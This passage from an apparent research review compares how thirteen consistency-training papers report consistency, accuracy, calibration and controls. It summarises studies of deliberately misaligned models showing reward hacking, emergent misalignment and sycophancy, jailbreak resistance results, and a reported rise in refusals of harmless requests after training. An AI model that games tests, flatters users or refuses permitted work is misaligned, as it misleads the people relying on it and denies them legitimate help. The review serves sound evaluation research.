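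When nobody can label the hard questions at all, a trainer can rehearse on a subject with a complete answer key:

1. Hide the labels for all questions above a chosen level of difficulty.
2. Run the consistency training on easy and hard questions together, and choose a checkpoint using only the easy labels.
3. Reveal the hard labels and measure accuracy on the hard questions at every checkpoint.
4. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the one that the hard labels would have picked. The difference in accuracy on a separate set of hard questions is the cost of having only easy labels.

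Repeating this test in several subjects would show how much the loss in accuracy varies. It can't show what happens on questions beyond human ability, because people had to answer the hard questions used in the test. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on such questions without anyone noticing until the consequences become serious.

They therefore recommend testing on data that contains the difficulties expected in real use, such as a tempting wrong answer. The professor's hint is a useful example because the researchers attached it at random, so accuracy can be reported separately for helpful and misleading hints. Suppose a model scores 75% with both kinds of hint before consistency training, then 98% with helpful hints and 56% with misleading ones afterwards. Its average has risen to 77%, but it has learned to rely on the professor. It will therefore do worse than before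 on any set of questions where the professor is usually wrong.

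## Which published results report consistency and accuracy separately?

Readers can work out where a gain in consistency came from only if the paper publishes the right measurements. The thirteen papers scored below are a selection that covers the main forms of consistency training described at the start. Many of them stand out for measuring accuracy carefully, so the selection probably makes the field look better than it is.

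In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models to ignore misleading cues in a prompt. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used votes to train a judge, a model that decides which of two responses is better.

### Six questions for each paper

- **Consistency:** Does the paper measure agreement or coherence before and after training? A curve of the majority-vote reward counts.
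- **Accuracy:** Does it measure accuracy before and after training, on gold labels that played no part in the training?
- **Pseudo-labels:** Does it report how many pseudo-labels were right?
- **Calibration:** Does it compare the level of confidence with accuracy? A paper scores "partly" if it gives only a Brier score or shows only that more confident answers are right more often.
- **Shared errors:** Does it measure whether the same errors recur across questions, samples or models?
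- **Control:** Does it include a run trained on gold labels, or continue training past the peak in accuracy? Another comparison run without the full consistency method scores "partly".

"No" means that the main results contain no such figure, and a dash means that the method doesn't use pseudo-labels.

| Paper | Form of training | Consistency | Accuracy | Pseudo-labels | Calibration | Shared errors | Control |
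|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority-vote reward | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Majority-vote and confidence rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Majority-vote reward with answer masking | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* | Majority-vote reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
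| Prasad and colleagues | Preference for popular answers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Votes for training a judge | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Temperature, Not Knowledge* | Repeated self-training | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Raj and colleagues | Reworded questions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Elazar and colleagues | Reworded facts | Yes | Yes | – | No | No | Partly |
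| Irpan and colleagues | Prompts with misleading cues | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Africa and Mani | Seven methods | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Wen and colleagues | Search for coherent labels | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Coherent probabilities | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | No | Yes |

Eight of the thirteen papers measure both consistency and accuracy. Three more measure accuracy and something close to consistency. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, Irpan and colleagues count how often a model resists a wrong suggestion, and Liang and colleagues count how often a judge is right whichever response comes first.

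Wen and colleagues report only accuracy. They search for coherent labels, but their main results don't show whether the trained model's own answers became more coherent. Africa and Mani measure how often models misbehave, but don't report consistency or benchmark accuracy before and after training. None of the thirteen papers reports consistency alone.

### Vote share and correctness in an early study

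Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B in rounds in 2024, before most studies of majority-vote rewards. The model answered each problem eight times, and training made it prefer a solution with the most popular answer to one with the least popular. Training weighted each pair by its gap in votes, so a pair with seven votes against one counted three times as much as a pair with four against two.

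They also trained the model with gold labels, using a similar method but a different number of problems.

| Accuracy | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of eight | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Votes, round 1 | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Votes, round 2 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Gold labels, round 1 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
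| Gold labels, round 2 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |

Sharpening alone would have left the accuracy of the vote on GSM8K near 51.8%, but the first round raised it by almost 20 points. The starting model had no instruction training, so it may have gained partly by learning to set out a solution and finish with a readable answer.

The second round looks more like sharpening. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose by 2.9 points while voting accuracy fell by 0.4. Prasad and colleagues suggest that voting helps less once a model becomes more consistent. But both figures changed by almost exactly the same amounts in the run with gold labels, so training on votes can't be the whole explanation. Without that control, the small fall would have looked like harm from using pseudo-labels.

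Results differed for the newer Llama-3.1 8B, whose vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 75.1% in the second round, but to 79.6% with gold labels. The two methods differed much less in single-answer accuracy (64.2% compared with 65.5%). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports the same pattern.

Prasad and colleagues report that the leading answer's average share of the vote rose in every round on all the datasets. They give three likely reasons but don't measure how much each contributed: the model became more accurate, preference training made its answers less varied, and it learned to give its majority answer more often. Counting pairs of matching right answers separately from pairs of matching wrong answers would have distinguished the first reason from the other two.

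The correlation between vote share and accuracy mentioned earlier is Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.89 with sixteen.

The calculation covers only the most and least popular answers to each question. An answer with one vote out of eight is usually wrong, so including such answers makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result supports preferring popular answers to unpopular ones, as the method does, but it is much weaker evidence of whether vote share can distinguish a correct majority from a wrong one.

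They also tested how large a majority to require before training on a MATH problem.

| Minimum share of the vote | Training pairs | Accuracy of preferred solutions minus rejected ones | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Stricter thresholds gave better but fewer pairs, and a mid-range threshold gave the best result. The paper doesn't report pseudo-label accuracy directly, but a 57-point accuracy gap between preferred and rejected solutions means at least 57% of the preferred ones were right. The researchers also used gold labels indirectly, choosing the threshold and checkpoint on a labelled development set.

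For ZebraLogic, the model was trained on the test puzzles themselves, without the answers. The share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 11.6% to 17.0% after the first round of training and 18.1% after the second. The share of individual cells it filled in correctly rose from 39.1% to 47.6%, then fell to 45.2%. Whether the second round improved accuracy therefore depends on which measure is used.

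### Votes with a memory

The judge in *ConsistRM* reads a question and two responses, writes a critique of each response and picks the better one. A vote for response 1 counts as −1 and a vote for response 2 as +1. The pseudo-label combines the current votes with the labels from earlier passes through the data:

pseudo-label = sign(average of current votes + average of earlier labels)

Suppose the current votes split five to three in favour of response 2, for an average of +0.25, and the earlier labels were response 1 twice and response 2 once, for an average of −0.33. The sum is negative, so the label is response 1 even though response 2 won the current vote. The history makes it harder for a temporary swing in the votes to change the label. Liang and colleagues also give a small bonus to rollouts that match the label and have critiques similar to the others.

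Unusually, they report pseudo-label accuracy at several points during training. It rose from 80.3% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. At 64 questions per step, their four passes through the data would take about 750 to 830 steps, so the published figures seem to cover less than half of the run and wouldn't show a later decline.

Another training run left out the questions whose pseudo-labels were wrong according to the gold labels. Average accuracy over five benchmarks went from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the wrong labels seem to have done little harm.

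The gold-label control makes the main result of *ConsistRM* less striking. The paper reports that its full method beats ordinary reinforcement learning on human preferences, but that method includes a bonus for similar critiques, which the gold-label run didn't have.

| Average over five benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Gold labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
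| Vote labels with memory | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Vote labels with memory and critique bonus | 71.0% | 73.5% |

Without the bonus, vote labels did slightly better than gold labels with one model and slightly worse with the other. That is still a good result for pseudo-labels. Showing that vote labels are better than gold labels would require a gold-label run with the same bonus.

The researchers also used human labels in the training, to discard the questions that the judge got right in all eight rollouts. Someone without labels couldn't repeat this step. Discarding them also removed the easiest questions, so 80.3% probably understates how accurate the votes would have been on the full set.

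Judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair. To measure this, Liang and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count a judgment only if it is right both times. They call the result a consistency score, but a judge that always prefers the worse response in both orders would score zero despite being perfectly consistent.

The paper also reports ordinary accuracy on the same benchmark, RewardBench. If accuracy is about the same in either order, the remaining shares can be calculated from these two figures. The table shows them for Qwen3-4B.

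| RewardBench | Before training | Gold labels | *ConsistRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 78.6% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Right in both orders | 69.7% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Right in one order (derived) | 17.8% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Wrong in both orders (derived) | 12.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Same choice in both orders (derived) | 82.2% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

By this estimate, *ConsistRM* made the judge 5.6 points more consistent. About 4.5 of those points came from judgments that were right in both orders. The other 1.1 came from judgments that were wrong in both, an increase small enough to be chance. Gold labels improved accuracy almost as much but barely changed how often the order changed the judgment. *ConsistRM* training therefore seems to reduce the effect of order.

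Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, protect their labels more strictly by calculating the consensus for every input before reinforcement learning begins and never updating it. They train a video generator, so their paper isn't in the table, but they warn of the same problem, that a reward for agreement can lead the model to outputs that agree and are wrong, such as marking nothing when asked to highlight an object.

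On mazes, the original model produced a valid route 59.1% of the time, and its consensus, the most common of ten routes, was valid 82.2% of the time. After training, 95.6% of single attempts were valid. The gain therefore went well beyond reproducing the original model's consensus, although an earlier stage of training had also improved the model that supplied the final labels.

### Do capability scores accompany gains against sycophancy?

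Irpan and colleagues compare two ways to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), described earlier, teaches the model to answer an altered prompt as it answered the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations on the altered prompt resemble those on the plain one.

The researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured how often the model avoided choosing it. They report the gains on this measure alongside accuracy on the unaltered questions. The training questions came from other datasets.

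| Model, before and after BCT | Avoids the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The avoidance score doesn't measure only consistency, because a model sometimes chooses the suggested answer when it would have chosen it anyway. Suppose a model ignores the user, is right on 61% of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly across the wrong options. On the other 39%, its answer will match the suggestion a third of the time, so it will avoid the suggestion on only 87% of questions, not 100%.

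An experiment with Gemma 2 2B supports this estimate. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the altered prompt, which largely hid the suggestion from it. The model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time with this method, compared with 61.7% after BCT. The BCT-trained model was therefore still far from ignoring the user's suggestion.

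The same arithmetic shows that better accuracy explains little of the improvement. Gemma 2 27B gained 1.8 points on MMLU, which would raise its avoidance score by about 0.6 points at most. The score actually rose by 9.6 points, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the model resisting the suggestion.

Accuracy also depended on the source of the training answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. A run with gold labels would also have shown how much the model lost by learning from its own mistakes.

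They applied the same methods to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But the second measurement showed that the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. The share of these it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another.

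A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak and be completely consistent. The two sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, chosen to be difficult, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would meet these refusals. Ordinary training on harmless requests might also correct the problem, as Irpan and colleagues expect.

For models trained to resist jailbreaks, the paper compares MMLU accuracy between training methods but not with the untrained model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% after BCT, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If the researchers measured both scores the same way, the training lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, whereas the same comparison shows no loss for the two Gemma 3 models.

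### Seven methods on deliberately misaligned models

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the behaviour that training makes consistent is bad. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 misaligned models:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test or scoring rule instead of doing the task.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow subject, here risky financial advice.
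- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, such as rating a restaurant highly because the review mentions its ambience.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the model produces its own training answers, for instance by choosing the most confident of three attempts or revising a draft. The other two are BCT and ACT. The table gives changes in percentage points, with those five methods averaged together.

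| Behaviour | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as copying a test's expected outputs or guessing what it checks, while sycophantic answers all follow much the same pattern of praise and confirmation. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

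That is a reasonable explanation, but they didn't measure whether the models became more consistent. They also trained models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without selecting answers or checking them for agreement. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left average sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Part of the fall in reward hacking therefore came from training on the model's own text, while the extra steps in the consistency methods seem to have contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

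The results also depended on the model. With the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points.

### Why MMLU would have missed these changes

Average MMLU accuracy was 38.51% after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and 38.54% after the last. Someone who checked only this benchmark would have concluded that the training had no effect.

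MMLU can't detect these behaviours because its questions don't include the conditions that trigger them. A sycophantic model may correctly answer that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 7 when asked directly, and get it wrong only when the user suggests 14. MMLU questions don't include a user's opinion. They also don't include test code to exploit, so a model that games its coding tests can score as well as one that doesn't.

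The comparison would also miss any change during the first epoch of training, because its first measurement comes after that epoch. Africa and Mani give an example with StrongREJECT, a test of how readily models comply with harmful requests. The average score was 0.0187 after both the first and the last epoch. But when they compared models before and after consistency training, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

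The paper also reports average MMLU accuracy of 28.2% for models trained with ACT and 25.7% for those trained with BCT, where guessing would give 25%. If these figures are right, the models had lost most of their ability to answer the questions, and the large falls in reward hacking might partly reflect general damage. But the paper's MMLU averages are inconsistent. For the other five methods, the averages by method come to about 52%, while the averages by model, from the same number of runs, come to about 33%. Accuracy before and after training for each run would show whether ACT and BCT damaged the models.

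A more suitable check would be accuracy on the same arithmetic problems without a suggested answer. If that held steady while sycophancy rose, the model could still solve the problems but would be agreeing with the user's suggested answer more often. If accuracy fell too, the model would also have become worse at arithmetic. The paper's evaluation includes such problems, but its main results don't give the scores.

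### What the gaps prevent readers from concluding

No paper in the table has a "yes" for all six questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* comes closest with five, though its main run lasted only 26 steps. The studies of majority-vote rewards are the most complete, probably because their mathematics problems come with answer keys, so checking the pseudo-labels takes almost no extra work.

The calibration column has the fewest entries. Only *Temperature, Not Knowledge* measures calibration fully, and it studies self-training without votes. (*TTCL*, discussed earlier, does so for majority voting but isn't in the selection.) The other papers show how many mistakes a trained model makes, but not whether it is less confident when it is wrong. This matters especially for the judge in *ConsistRM*, because other models might learn from its decisions.

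The column for shared errors is nearly as empty. Ye and colleagues measured how often the model answered "1" across different questions, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured whether errors on different questions pushed the model in the same direction. Neither compared the trained model's wrong answers with those of other models, so these papers don't show whether a second model would be a good check on the first.

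Only three papers fully report pseudo-label accuracy. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a poor result came from wrong labels or from another part of training. The clearest example is the disagreement about BCT, which reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues but increased it for Africa and Mani. According to Africa and Mani, their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. Grading the target answers in both studies would have tested this explanation directly, but neither paper reports doing so.

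Eight papers score "yes" in the control column, but only Shafayat et al., He et al. and Ye et al. continued majority-vote training well past the peak in accuracy. Prasad et al. stopped after three rounds, and Liang et al. after four passes through their data. Both groups' gold-label runs show that pseudo-labels worked about as well as gold labels over that period, but not that accuracy would have held up with more training.
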